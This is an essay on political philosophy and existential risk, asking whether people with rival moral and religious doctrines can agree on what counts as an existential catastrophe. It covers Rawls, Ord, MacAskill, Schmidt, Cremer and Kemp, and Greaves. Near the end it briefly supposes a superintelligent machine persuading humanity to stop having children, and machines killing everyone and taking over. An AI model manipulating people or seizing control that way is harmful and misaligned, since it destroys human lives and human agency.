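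Another reply uses the doctrine of double effect, which Aquinas introduced. It sometimes permits us to cause a harm we foresee but do not intend, and hardly anyone developing a dangerous technology intends to end the world. But the doctrine applies only if the good we aim at is proportionate to the harm and we cannot achieve it more safely. Riedener suggests that our present conduct fails these conditions, comparing it to speeding through a pedestrian crossing to be on time for a faculty meeting.

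A Christian might also say that charity begins with our neighbours, and that people dying of hunger today come before people who may live in a million years. Riedener answers that preventing our own extinction falls under the duty not to kill, rather than under charity. That duty is just as strong if the victim dies in a thousand years, and giving more to the poor does not make up for neglecting it. It also does not permit every means of reducing the risk. A Thomist must not murder an innocent scientist to reduce it, although a utilitarian presumably should.

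This is probably the best available example of what Rawls asked for, since the believer's concern comes from the centre of her faith and has a definite weight there. However, Riedener considers only extinction that we cause ourselves and in which no other intelligence takes our place. He thinks letting an asteroid kill us might be less grave, though still a large moral failure. He leaves open whether turning into a non-human artificial intelligence would frustrate humanity's natural end or fulfil it.

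The duty also belongs to humanity collectively, and it is less clear what it demands of a particular farmer or nun. Most people can meet a duty not to destroy the world fairly well without doing anything special, but it demands much more of the laboratories and governments that create the danger.

### What secular doctrines say we would lose

Most people feel that extinction would be terrible for reasons beyond the deaths it involves. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. The difference is that others will outlive them, and he asks why that matters.

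*On the survival of humanity* (Frick, 2017) compares two reasons to care about human survival. One is that we have reason to maximise the number of happy lives. The other, which resembles Riedener's third argument but leaves out God, is that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, like natural wonders and great works of art. On this view, the right response to humanity's value is to preserve it. Similarly, one can think it would be terrible for tigers to die out without wanting as many tigers as possible.

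The second answer, Frick's, lets people object to a painless end of the species even if they think that adding another happy person doesn't in itself make the world better. They would have no objection if the value of additional lives were the only reason for humanity to continue. Frick's view also suits a Kantian or an Aristotelian better than Leech's argument does, because preserving a valuable thing is closer to honouring it than to producing more of it.

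In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler examines how much we already depend on the people who will come after us. He asks readers to imagine learning that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after their death. In another case, from a P. D. James novel, everyone becomes infertile but nobody dies early. Neither event shortens the reader's life, yet Scheffler expects that most of us would feel something close to despair, and that many of the things we now do would seem pointless.

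An article in the New Statesman (2020) makes a similar argument. Medical researchers and political activists often work towards goals that only later generations will reach. Philosophy, literature, sport and religion are meaningful partly because they began before us and others will continue them. Leech notes that, on Scheffler's account, even an egoist has to care about extinction.

This gives many people a motive they can recognise without any theory of value, but it seems to fade for the distant future. A cancer researcher needs there to be patients in fifty years, but hardly in fifty thousand. Toby Handfield, in a paper for the *Journal of Moral Philosophy*, argues that the main reasons to prolong the species are partial ones like this, which arise from the attachments and projects of whichever generations come last. He thinks impartial reasons will eventually favour ending the species,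 so our descendants may face a tragic choice between the two kinds of reason.

Contractualists have a narrower view of what is wrong with extinction. They hold, roughly, that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it could reasonably be rejected by somebody, and they count only the reasons that individuals have on their own behalf. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, bring existing people pain or death, and traumatise them psychologically. She argues that a contractualist can admit only the last two, because people who never exist cannot reject a principle and civilisation is not an individual with reasons of its own. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object to how both she and Frick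 dismiss the interests of people who might have lived.

The disagreement follows a distinction that Torres (2025) draws in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* between going extinct, a process that may be violent or gentle, and being extinct, the condition that follows. Finneron-Burns objects only to the process, while Frick also objects to the condition. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) calls positions like Finneron-Burns's equivalence views and positions like Frick's further-loss views. If Finneron-Burns is right, contractualists and Thomists would both oppose a nuclear war that kills everyone, but contractualists would have no objection to a peaceful and voluntary extinction.

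### Confucian, African and Buddhist sources

All the routes so far start from European or American philosophy, which is a poor sample of the world's doctrines. Recent work on other traditions contains much about posterity, but little of it deals directly with extinction.

*What Is the Meaning of Reproduction for Individuals* (2025) collects Confucian reasons for continuing human life. The *Book of Changes*, a Confucian classic, describes giving life as the great virtue of Heaven and Earth. The Tang dynasty scholar Kong Yingda explained that this virtue is great because it is constant, and that giving life only once would not be enough. Some seven centuries earlier, Dong Zhongshu called Heaven benevolent because it creates and nurtures living things without being compelled to. He thought human benevolence comes from Heaven.

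The rites for the ancestors tie each family to the same process. They present a life as something that comes from earlier lives and shows its meaning in giving rise to the next. Mencius, the most influential Confucian after Confucius, said that having no descendants was the worst way to fail one's parents.

This could easily be turned into an argument against human extinction. The last generation would end every family line at once, and nobody would remain to honour the dead. But the paper is about why an individual today might want a child, and it defends parenthood as a choice that people may decline. A Confucian who accepts that each person may decline still needs to explain why it would be wrong for everyone to do so.

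In *Moral Duties Towards Future Generations*, Nyamudo (2026) writes from the southern African ethic of Ubuntu, according to which we become persons through our relations with others. He argues that a community includes its past, present and future members, and that people not yet born therefore have dignity. They already influence what we do, as an expected child does when her parents prepare a home for her. He quotes the Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu, who wrote that the Western philosophical debate about whether the unborn have rights would baffle any traditional African.

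Ubuntu treats taking part in communal life as central to being a person, which unborn people can't do. Nyamudo replies to this objection that potential relationships count too. Still, he gives priority to the living. If a storm destroyed people's homes, he says, the state should spend gold it had been saving for future generations, because the victims need help now and a later government can save again.

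His argument concerns what we owe to future people and, like the Rawlsian argument from just savings, seems to presuppose that there will be some. He says future generations belong to the community because we create them. If we created none, it is not obvious which member of the community we would have failed. An Ubuntu thinker could perhaps answer that we would have failed the ancestors, who entrusted the land to us so that we would pass it on.

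Buddhist thought fits the idea of existential risk less easily. Buddhists traditionally picture a universe that passes through endless cycles and contains many kinds of beings, any of whom may be reborn as another, so the end of humanity on one planet would hardly be the end of everything. A Buddhist has more reason to fear the loss of the Dharma, the teaching that leads beings out of suffering. The Future of Life Institute's *A Buddhist Perspective on AI* raises a related worry that digital platforms that capture our attention may take away our freedom to direct it, and without that freedom we cannot form intentions that are truly our own. Even a rich and populous civilisation could lose this freedom without noticing.

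### People who would not mind

Some doctrines reject concern for human survival. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), the South African philosopher David Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a serious harm. In his view, the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives somebody. He infers from this asymmetry that a person who is never born avoids all of life's pains and misses nothing. Benatar concludes that it would be better if humanity died out, though he wants this to happen through people ceasing to have children, not through killing.

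Many people whose ethics centre on suffering reject Benatar's asymmetry but still doubt that survival is a good aim. Absolute negative utilitarians count only suffering, so they don't regard the happiness that extinction would prevent as a loss. Others hold less extreme views but fear a future with suffering on an unimaginable scale, perhaps because people have carried it to other planets. *Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, describes the fear that humanity ought to die out and that people working to save it are doing astronomical harm.

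Deep ecologists hold that other living things have value beyond their use to us. Most of them want fewer people, and only some would welcome a world with none. Leech remarks that even this minority would have to hope for a disaster that killed every human but spared other life, and would still have to oppose any that killed everything. One reader of Leech's post argued that other species will need us, because the brightening sun will wipe most of them out within a billion years unless somebody shades the Earth. Leech suspected that this would not persuade a deep ecologist, who probably values whatever would happen without us, including the extinctions.

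Believers who leave humanity's end to God surely far outnumber antinatalists. Another reader of the post suggested that deciding how many people there should be is God's task, not ours, and that humanity may already have obeyed the command in Genesis to fill the earth. Riedener mentions a colleague, Dominic Roser, who thinks Christianity calls for giving up some control over the future. Riedener also acknowledges that Saint Paul seems to have thought it best if everyone were celibate, and that the Cathars, a medieval Christian movement, considered reproduction evil.

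Unlike Benatar, many of these Christians believe that history is moving towards a last judgment and a new creation, so they would regard its end, if it came from God, as a fulfilment. Riedener's comparison with brakes may persuade them to take precautions against nuclear war, but it gives them no reason to call the end of human life on Earth a catastrophe in itself.

### Could Rawls exclude them?

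An overlapping consensus needs the support of reasonable doctrines only, so Rawls could ignore these dissenters if they were unreasonable. In *Political Liberalism*, reasonable people offer others fair terms of cooperation, keep to them if others do, and accept that the burdens of judgment lead honest people to different conclusions. By this standard, a doctrine can be reasonable even if it is bleak, eccentric or false.

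By this standard Benatar qualifies, since he tries to persuade people and leaves them free to have children. So does a believer who expects the last judgment but lets her neighbours pay for asteroid detection. Someone who would release a pathogen to end all suffering does not qualify, because nobody could offer that to others as fair terms. Nor does Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese apocalyptic sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Rawls would exclude such people because of what they are prepared to do to others, and he would have to exclude someone who killed to help humanity survive for that same reason.

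A harder case is a citizen who votes against spending on pandemic prevention because she thinks most lives contain more suffering than happiness. Her vote is lawful, but few of her fellow citizens could be expected to accept her premise, so it should probably not decide what the state does. The same applies to a citizen who votes for the spending because trillions of happy lives would make the universe better. Public reason rules out both arguments, so supporters must defend the spending on more ordinary grounds, such as protecting people alive today.

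Rawls might also say that antinatalism is too rare to matter, since he was mainly interested in doctrines that could win and keep a substantial following. Doctrines that discourage everyone from having children can struggle to do this. The Shakers, a celibate Christian sect, once had several thousand members in the United States and now have a handful. But leaving people out because they are few relies on the balance of forces, as Rawls said a truce does. Nor would this argument justify leaving out the believers who entrust humanity's end to God, because there are too many of them.

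Some people deny that the absence of human beings would be a moral disaster. If Rawls cannot exclude their doctrines as unreasonable, there is no overlapping consensus that it would be one. There may still be a narrower consensus that nobody may kill everyone. Benatar can agree to this because he thinks that death harms people who already exist. The contractualist, the Thomist and the believer awaiting judgment can agree as well, each for moral reasons. But this is a prohibition on mass killing and, like the argument from the original position, it gives extinction no special place.

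### One conclusion, several objects

Even without the dissenters, the agreement is weaker than it looks. Rawls wanted people with different doctrines to reach the same conclusion from their own premises. Adherents of the doctrines described here seem to reach different conclusions and state them in the same words, because they mean different things by "humanity" and by its survival.

Finneron-Burns (2024), in *Humanity*, doubts that most people, when pressed, would say that humanity is simply all living humans. They seem to mean something more like a corporation, which exists independently of its members. She also notices that many definitions of humanity contain some of the reasons for valuing it. Frick left open what humanity's survival would consist in. Ord uses "humanity" broadly enough to cover very different beings whom we might become or create. A Confucian who cares about the family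 line might ask whether such beings would still honour their ancestors, while an astronomer of Scheffler's kind might be content if they finished her catalogue of the stars. Torres argues that "human extinction" has several meanings, and that people who use different ones can reach conflicting conclusions about which future would be best.

Leech's argument shows this weakness most clearly. Leech concludes that reducing existential risk is good because it protects the conditions for whatever fills the blank. People who fill the blank differently want to protect different things, and their aims have only survival in common. For someone who values only religion, a future in which science flourishes but no believers remain is as complete a loss as extinction. Oesterheld's list also includes racism and subordination. By the same argument, a convinced racist has a reason to keep humanity alive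 so that some people can go on ruling others, though he and his victims would agree on little beyond the need to prevent extinction.

This kind of agreement holds up badly when power shifts. While several groups compete, each can support a general effort to keep everyone alive. A group that became dominant would have less reason to keep the common definition, and might well describe the loss of the good it values most as the ruin of humanity. Leech seems aware of a related danger, and warns that convergence is often suspicious when people are trying to persuade themselves or others.

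Riedener, Frick and Scheffler do better than this, because they explain why survival matters as more than a means to something else. Freyenhagen finds three steps in Rawls. The first is to write down a shared conception that everyone can examine, and the second is for people to ask whether their own doctrine supports it. These philosophers have made a good start on the second step without the first. Until somebody writes down such a conception, a Thomist and a utilitarian who both say they oppose existential risk cannot tell whether they oppose the same thing.

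## Keeping futures open as a neutral aim

A Thomist and a utilitarian want different futures, but each needs their preferred future to remain possible. Perhaps they could agree to keep the choice of future open without agreeing on what humanity should become. They could then count an event as an existential catastrophe if it takes that choice away.

### Security first, reflection later

Ord's *The Precipice* contains the best-known version of this idea. He ties humanity's potential to the set of futures still available to it. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes him as making "a deliberate choice" not to define exactly how the set determines the potential. In an interview with Andy Fitch, he called present-day humanity "pluripotent", biologists' word for cells that can still grow into many kinds of tissue. Extinction, permanent collapse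 or inescapable tyranny would end this pluripotency.

Ord recommends a three-phase strategy. Humanity first reaches existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". It then holds a Long Reflection to work out what to do with its potential, and tries to achieve that potential only afterwards.

The requirement that existential risk stay low is demanding. According to Ord's figures, collected in the essay *What is existential security*, a steady risk of 1 per cent per century would leave humanity only another hundred centuries on average. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century, to 0.9 per cent, then 0.81 and so on, the risks of all future centuries would add up to 10 per cent, and humanity would have a slightly better than 90 per cent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. The essay adds that a tiny constant risk would also suffice, since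 one in 100 trillion per year comes to about 1 per cent over a trillion years.

Ord told Fitch that the Long Reflection could last for centuries, as a public conversation that people could join if they wished. They would discuss whether to alter human bodies, whether to create one unified future or let many different ones unfold, and whether scattered civilisations would need a constitution to prevent war between them. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Long reflection* lists proposed lengths from centuries to millions of years. The 2026 essay *For A Deep Reflection* notes that Ord didn't intend an exact plan, and argues that advanced AI could do a thousand years of such thinking in a few years.

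Rawls took the question of the best way to live off the political agenda for good, because he expected free people never to agree about it. The Long Reflection only postpones it. If the burdens of judgment are permanent, centuries of free discussion may well produce more doctrines rather than one answer, and humanity would still have to choose among them. Ord's question about a constitution is different, since people could settle the terms on which civilisations live side by side without deciding whose way of life is best. A Rawlsian could support a long reflection about fair terms of coexistence, but would have much less reason to support one that ended by choosing a single vision for everybody.

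### Primary goods for a whole society

Rawls compared citizens' shares of primary goods, such as liberties and income, without judging their aims. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill suggests that there are also "societal primary goods", which would benefit a society whatever future its people wanted. His provisional list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge and technological capability, the ability to avoid war, and very low levels of catastrophic risk.

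MacAskill argues that we can recognise a good waystation without knowing our destination. A teenager may have no idea what to do with her life but still know that a good education will keep her options open. In a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, Ord likens a civilisation that permanently gave up technological progress to a child whose parents chose not to educate it. Nobody suffers at first, yet the choice may lock in a terrible outcome.

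Education is a questionable example of a neutral good. In 1972 the United States Supreme Court allowed Amish parents in Wisconsin to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about fourteen. The parents feared that high school would draw the children away from their faith and their farming life. More schooling would have given each child more options but made their parents' way of life less likely to survive. Technological capability could do the same to a whole society. People who want a low-technology world have little use for it, and once it exists somebody will probably use it.

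Rawls could say that nobody has to use their primary goods, since a monk can give his income away. A society's options are harder for an individual to decline, because the monk cannot opt out of a world in which his neighbours' grandchildren redesign their own biology.

MacAskill lists "preserving optionality" separately from the societal primary goods, in a second group of conditions that help a society steer towards the best states and away from dystopias. This seems right, because openness matters more to people who think they may not yet know which states are best than to believers who are sure of the answer. Of everything MacAskill lists, a very low risk of catastrophe is probably closest to what Rawls meant by a primary good.

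### Schmidt's long-term liberalism

Ord wants to preserve the options of humanity as a whole. Schmidt (2023), in *The freedom of future people*, starts from the options of individuals. He defends "long-term liberalism", the view that freedom should be a central goal of institutions and policies, and that we should often be particularly concerned with people's freedom in the distant future. He mentions a German Constitutional Court ruling that a climate law violated a constitutional duty to protect freedom over time because it left too much of the work of cutting emissions to later years.

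Schmidt uses "freedom" to mean option-freedom, which depends on what a person can and cannot do. He prefers the account on which she is free to do something if and only if she is able to do it, rather than a rival account on which she is free to do it as long as nobody prevents her. Her overall freedom depends on how many options she has and, most theorists add, on how good they are. Schmidt doesn't offer a standard for judging the quality of options or for deciding what counts as a single option. He assumes that plausible standards exist for both, but notes that the way options are counted matters, since two wine cellars give a person more freedom than two bottles of wine.

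His main argument is that freedom has "non-specific value", a term he takes from the political philosopher Ian Carter. We value money not only for the things we now plan to buy, but also because we can spend it on whatever we want later. Freedom is useful in the same way, because people's tastes and values change, they need to try things before committing, and they learn from one another's experiments. Schmidt thinks these reasons grow stronger over long periods, since people centuries from now will probably want lives very unlike ours.

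He sets public-reason liberalism aside in a footnote, so anyone who wants to connect his view with Rawls has to make that argument themselves. The idea of non-specific value is the best basis for it. The believer and the follower of Mill in Rawls's model case can both value freedom for their own moral reasons, and so can someone who thinks she may be wrong.

But they may not support what Schmidt wants, which is to increase the total amount of freedom, giving extra weight to people who have little. Rawls gave priority to a list of particular liberties and denied that liberty as such had any special value. A religious traditionalist could accept every liberty on Rawls's list and still think that having more ways to live is no improvement. Schmidt considers a second reason to protect freedom, which is that respect for persons requires us to guarantee everyone, including future people, a certain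 amount of it. Rival doctrines could more easily agree on that minimum than on maximizing freedom, but adopting it would bring us back to something like the moral-powers definition.

Suppose nobody in the devout, low-technology world coerces anybody. If freedom requires ability, its people are much less free than we are, because they cannot fly to another continent or cure an infection. If freedom requires only that nobody interferes, they may be as free as we are. Schmidt says that most of his arguments would work on either account, but whether this world is less free than ours depends on which account we use.

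### Does it survive disputes about population?

Population ethics is the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist, and its theories conflict badly. *For A Deep Reflection* gives the example of creating enormous numbers of barely happy minds. Total utilitarianism might favour this outcome, but it would be terrible according to another theory, on which lives below a certain level of welfare make the world worse.

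Schmidt argues that long-term liberalism is "surprisingly robust" across such disputes. He distinguishes actions that help humanity survive from actions that improve its course if it does. Preventing a permanent dictatorship is of the second kind, and it does well on nearly every theory. It increases total freedom, average freedom per person, and the chance that some people will reach very high levels of freedom. It can do well even on some theories in which outcomes matter only through their effects on people, if the comparison is between types of possible people rather than particular individuals.

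Preventing extinction has less support. The case for it is most direct if we add up everyone's freedom. If we care about average or peak freedom, the case holds only if future people are likely to be much freer than we are. The duty of respect hardly supports preventing extinction, since Schmidt assumes that this duty gives us no reason to create free people. On that view, extinction is objectionable mainly because of any freedom people lose on the way to it.

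Schmidt has another argument that doesn't depend on population ethics. If someone intends to play Russian roulette with him in his sleep at some point this year, he is already less free, because he is less likely to be able to carry out his own plans. Catastrophic risks reduce the freedom of everyone alive in the same way. This is a good reason to reduce them, but like the argument from the original position, it doesn't show that extinction is a special kind of loss.

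### The circularity objection

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, object that Ord has his phases in the wrong order, because we have to know what our potential is before we can tell what threatens it. Ord leaves that question to the Long Reflection, which comes after humanity has reached existential security, so it is hard to see how anyone could know that humanity had reached it.

Ord's arithmetic has the same problem. An estimate such as 1 per cent per century depends on which outcomes we count as existential catastrophes. Convergence Analysis quotes him as listing "worlds that lock in a single fundamentalist religion" among plausible examples of a dystopia that people might want. If such worlds count, security requires us to make them unlikely, so we have answered part of the question before the reflection begins.

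Cremer and Kemp allow the reasonable reply that almost nobody would want to live in a nuclear winter, and that an asteroid strike could remove many plausibly good options at once. People who disagree or are undecided about humanity's potential can still recognize such events as losses. The circularity does no harm in these cases, because the events would count as losses under every candidate for that potential.

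They expect much less agreement about outcomes other than extinction. Ord counts a permanent return to foraging as a catastrophe, but they see no obvious reason why someone who values virtue, freedom or equality should find a future without industry abhorrent.

They also doubt that we can make humanity safe without choosing between values. EA Forum cites Felix Stocker and Robin Hanson for a similar criticism: nearly eliminating existential risk would require irreversible decisions about world government, space settlement and human enhancement, which the reflection was meant to settle. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes such a case, in which small terrorist groups have gained the ability to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but it would make the future 5 per cent less valuable by permanently reducing cultural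 and moral diversity and increasing authoritarian control.

Suppose a future without the world government is worth 100, or 99 in expected value after allowing for the risk of extinction. With the government, humanity is certain to survive and its future is worth 95, so the safer choice is worse. But the 5 per cent loss is a judgment about what diversity and liberty are worth. Someone who put the loss at half a per cent would value the future under the government at 99.5 and vote for it.

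### Counting futures

Counting the futures that remain, as a way to avoid such judgments, faces two problems. First, few events make any future strictly impossible, so we would have to count only live possibilities, and as Greaves points out, whether a possibility is live depends on how probable it is. Kritika Maheshwari raises the second problem in *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, a review of *The Precipice*. Some open futures are full of genocide and war, so if extinction is bad because it closes futures, it is bad partly because it closes those. She suggests counting only good futures, and Ord's phrase "a bad set of futures" already suggests this approach.

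A small invented example shows what this involves. Suppose five futures are live:

1. a devout, low-technology Earth;
2. a high-technology Earth with many cultures and unaltered human beings;
3. posthumans spread among the stars;
4. a civilisation of digital minds;
5. a permanent tyranny.

Governments must decide whether to permanently ban the enhancement and replacement of human beings, and neither choice keeps all five futures open. A ban closes the third and fourth. Without one, some people will acquire powers that put a low-technology world out of reach, which closes the first. The other two stay open either way.

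| Way of counting | Permanent ban | No ban |
|---|---|---|
| Each future counts once | 3 | 4 |
| The same, leaving out tyranny | 2 | 3 |
| The same, with the devout Earth divided into four religions | 5 | 3 |
| A transhumanist's weights (1, 10, 50, 50, 0) | 11 | 110 |
| A believer's weights (100, 20, 1, 0, 0) | 120 | 21 |

Counting each future once makes tyranny worth as much as any other future, despite the method's apparent impartiality. Leaving tyranny out requires a value judgment, though one that few people would dispute. Dividing the devout Earth by religion reverses the result, and there is no factual answer to whether four kinds of devotion make four futures or one. A transhumanist may see them all as alike, while a believer may see little difference between posthumans and digital minds. The values are explicit in the last two rows. Also multiplying each weight by the probability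 of that future would give us Greaves's expected value again, and someone would still have to supply V.

### What stays neutral

Some comparisons have the same result however we weight the futures. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave zero in every row of the table. More generally, if one policy keeps open every future that another does, plus some extra ones, nobody can object to the first policy unless they think one of the extra futures would be bad, or that having it available would do harm. This rule settles few real choices, because most policies open some futures by closing others.

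Extinction is irreversible, which gives another reason to avoid it that people with different values can share. If humanity survives now, it can still decide to die out later. So even someone who is unsure whether humanity should continue has a reason to wait. This will not persuade someone who is certain that life does more harm than good, since they believe each new generation adds to the harm.

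The same reasoning supports delaying the choice in the table. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests ways to delay decisions that later generations could not undo, such as treaties that lapse unless governments renew them and a temporary ban on claiming resources in space. A temporary ban on altering human beings would keep all five futures open while it lasted and give each side time to persuade the other.

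The delay would not affect everyone equally, however. A believer who hopes for a settled, devout world loses little if everyone waits a century, but a transhumanist who hopes to become posthuman herself will be dead by then. Governments would also have to stop anyone who tried to go ahead early, perhaps through a strong world government, even though the delay was supposed to give us time to consider whether to create one.

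An agreement to wait may also be only a truce, which each side accepts because it cannot yet impose the future it prefers. To keep the agreement after winning power, a side would need a moral reason to leave its rivals' futures open. People have such a reason if they think they might be mistaken, or if they think a good future loses much of its worth when it is forced on others.

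## Limiting the concept to extinction and measurable harm

Every way of weighing humanity's possible futures has relied on someone's values. One response is to stop weighing them and describe events that people want to avoid, such as everyone dying, or a quarter of humanity dying within a few decades. A Thomist and a utilitarian could then settle whether such an event had happened by counting the living, without agreeing on humanity's purpose.

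### Separating risks from futures

Cremer and Kemp propose something close to this. They would split the study of existential risk into four subjects:

- extinction ethics, on how good or bad human extinction would be according to different moral views;
- existential ethics, on how good or bad different forms of society would be, and so on what humanity's potential is;
- catastrophic risks, on what causes global catastrophes and how likely they are;
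- extinction risks, on what makes human extinction more likely, including those catastrophes.

Philosophers would mainly study the two kinds of ethics, while scientists studied the two kinds of risk. An epidemiologist can estimate whether an engineered virus would reach every inhabited island without knowing whether people ought to settle other planets. In the 2024 version of their paper, Cremer and Kemp add that defining existential risk by lost value "invariably ties the field to a particular group's value system". They also complain that journalists keep reporting Ord's one-in-six estimate as the chance of extinction, although it covers other existential catastrophes too.

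It is easy to mistake an estimate of existential risk for an estimate of extinction risk. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reviews the evidence on a deliberately simple question: "what could kill everyone, and how likely is it to happen?" Yet it compares Ord's one in six with a 2008 survey in which experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 19 per cent, and describes the two figures as similar. If much of Ord's figure comes from disasters that people survive, the similarity is weak evidence that the two estimates agree about extinction.

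The approach works well where the review keeps to extinction and deaths. Astronomers have tracked about 95 per cent of the asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and the estimated chance of one hitting Earth in the coming century is 1 in 120,000. On nuclear war, one team estimates that a conflict between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, mostly because smoke would block sunlight and crops would fail. Another team expects less soot and a milder outcome. The disagreement is serious, but a Catholic and an atheist can follow it equally well because it concerns the amount of soot.

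*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a formula that helps to show what the separation requires:

E[L] = P(E) × E[L | E]

If a loss L occurs only when an event E happens, the expected loss is the probability of E, P(E), multiplied by the average loss when E happens. People with different values can share an estimate of P(E) and each supply their own L, but only if they can describe E without mentioning L. If E means "an event that destroys most of the future's value", the believer and the transhumanist will disagree about its probability as well, because they have different events in mind.

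Cremer and Kemp leave the definition of existential risk to existential ethics, where each moral view would presumably produce its own, so they do not quite offer a shared concept. People would instead share the study of extinction and catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp also concede that risk analysis will always depend partly on values, and that we need some existential ethics to judge whether a precaution is proportionate.

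### How many deaths?

In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) offer working definitions of three risks. Extinction risk is the probability of human extinction within a given period. Global catastrophic risk is the probability of losing 25 per cent of the world's population, along with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, within years or decades. Global decimation risk is defined the same way, but with a loss of 10 per cent. With just over eight billion people alive, these thresholds are roughly two billion and 800 million deaths. Kemp, Xu and colleagues call the thresholds partly arbitrary, but intend the lower one to mark a loss with historical precedent and the higher one a loss without precedent.

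Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, uses the same definitions and argues that it isn't sensible to ask whether climate change is an existential threat, since the answer depends on what one thinks humanity's potential is. He asks instead whether ecological collapse could cause human extinction. Forecasters have made a similar choice. Karger explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that his team split existential catastrophe into human extinction and the death of at least 10 per cent of the world's population within five years.

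Other researchers set a much lower threshold. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that Bostrom and Milan Ćirković suggested 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage. The 1918 influenza killed an estimated 17 million to 100 million people, which passes that threshold but is well short of 10 per cent of the world's population.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) combines the two approaches awkwardly. It defines catastrophic risk by widespread harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, but defines existential risk by the loss of what Ord calls humanity's "potential". The world could drift peacefully into the devout, low-technology life without any such harm, and a transhumanist would still say that humanity had lost its potential. On that view, the outcome would be existential but not catastrophic, even though the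 paper treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk.

Counting deaths does involve value judgements, because it gives every life the same weight and leaves out illness and the loss of cultures, which Kemp and colleagues say we should also consider. A disaster that killed every member of a nation of fifty million would fall far below the 10 per cent threshold, though nothing could be worse for that nation. Still, most reasonable doctrines accept that each life matters, and no religious doctrine depends on whether the threshold is 10 or 25 per cent.

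### Greaves's attempts to define extinction

Even a definition limited to extinction seems to need a qualifier. Greaves first tries the simplest possible definition, that an event is an existential catastrophe if and only if it is the extinction of the human species. She then adds "premature", as Bostrom did, because humanity must die out eventually.

Like Bostrom, she also drops the reference to our species. She argues that, from an impartial point of view, it need not be a catastrophe if other beings take our place, provided they have what makes humans special. In her view, that is our intelligence and our high degree of sentience, meaning a large capacity for well-being. She therefore replaces "the human species" with intelligent, sentient life.

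This life need not be on Earth, because our descendants might flourish on other planets after Earth became uninhabitable. But the survival of an unrelated alien civilisation would not make up for losing everyone here. She therefore uses "Earth-originating" to cover both cases, and arrives at "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

Greaves classes this definition as purely descriptive, meaning that it uses no evaluative concepts. That is doubtful, because calling an ending premature implies that it ought to have come later. For a total utilitarian, extinction is premature as long as more happy lives are possible. Benatar would hardly ever consider it premature, provided nobody is killed. Many believers would say that an end chosen by God comes at the right time. However, "premature" is easy to replace. Kemp and colleagues refer to a given period, and anyone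 can apply a phrase such as "extinction before 2200". Choosing that date determines which dangers to study, and doesn't imply that extinction in 2201 would be acceptable.

Values are harder to avoid when deciding whose extinction counts. Greaves asks what makes humans matter and counts anything with that property as part of humanity. Finneron-Burns takes much the same approach in *'Humanity'* but reaches a different result because she values different things. She defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. If everyone uploaded their mind to a computer and no biological humans remained, humanity would be extinct on her definition, however happy the uploads were, but not necessarily on Greaves's. Finneron-Burns also imagines a virus that takes away everyone's ability to reason. She and Greaves would both have to say that humanity was gone, even though billions of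 biological humans were still alive.

The word "sentient" causes a further difficulty because scientists have no uncontroversial test for whether a machine feels anything. If machines replaced us, people could agree on every observable fact and still dispute whether extinction had occurred. So even a descriptive definition can be impossible to apply using only common sense and settled science.

Cremer and Kemp would rather study *Homo sapiens*, because the species exists, researchers can investigate it, and its members can say what future they want. This approach still needs a threshold for how few survivors count as extinction, but such a number is easy to agree on. Finneron-Burns doubts that humanity would survive in any sense that matters if only one man and one woman were left, and Karger's forecasters counted a population below 5,000 as extinction.

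Defining "human" as the biological species also makes some disagreements easier to see. As Torres points out, two people may both say that we should avoid human extinction while one of them is working to create the posthumans who will replace the other's descendants. Finneron-Burns cites the philosopher Derek Shiller, who argues that we should engineer our own extinction to free resources for artificial beings with better lives. Under the species definition, Shiller and anyone else who wants machines to replace us have to defend extinction openly.

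Violent replacement matters less to this dispute. If machines killed everyone and took over, someone who counts the machines as part of humanity could deny that humanity was extinct. But more than eight billion people would be dead, so anyone who defines the disaster by deaths would say it had happened, whatever the machines were like.

### One event, two doctrines

Greaves rejects the extinction definition mainly because it leaves out disasters that people survive, so she turns to expected value. But people disagree about what is valuable. Suppose everyone freely decides not to have children, and the last person dies about 120 years later. Torres imagines a superintelligent machine persuading people to do this. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian who counted the happiness of everyone who might ever live, called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes",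 but Jan Narveson, a utilitarian who counts only effects on particular people, sees nothing bad in it.

If the concept is limited to extinction, the two philosophers agree that this event falls under it but disagree almost completely about how bad it is.

If an existential catastrophe is a large loss of value, Sidgwick and Narveson must each supply their own values for Greaves's formula. To use invented numbers, Sidgwick might put the loss from immediate, painless extinction at 100, with 5 for the remaining lifetimes of people now alive and 95 for everyone who would have come later. The childless decline loses only the 95. With α at 0.9 the threshold is 90, so Sidgwick counts the decline as an existential catastrophe. Narveson counts only the 5 for immediate extinction, so his threshold is 4.5. He sees no loss in the decline, because everybody lives out their life, so for him it is not an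 existential catastrophe. Both could sign a declaration that existential catastrophes are terrible, but they would mean different things by it.

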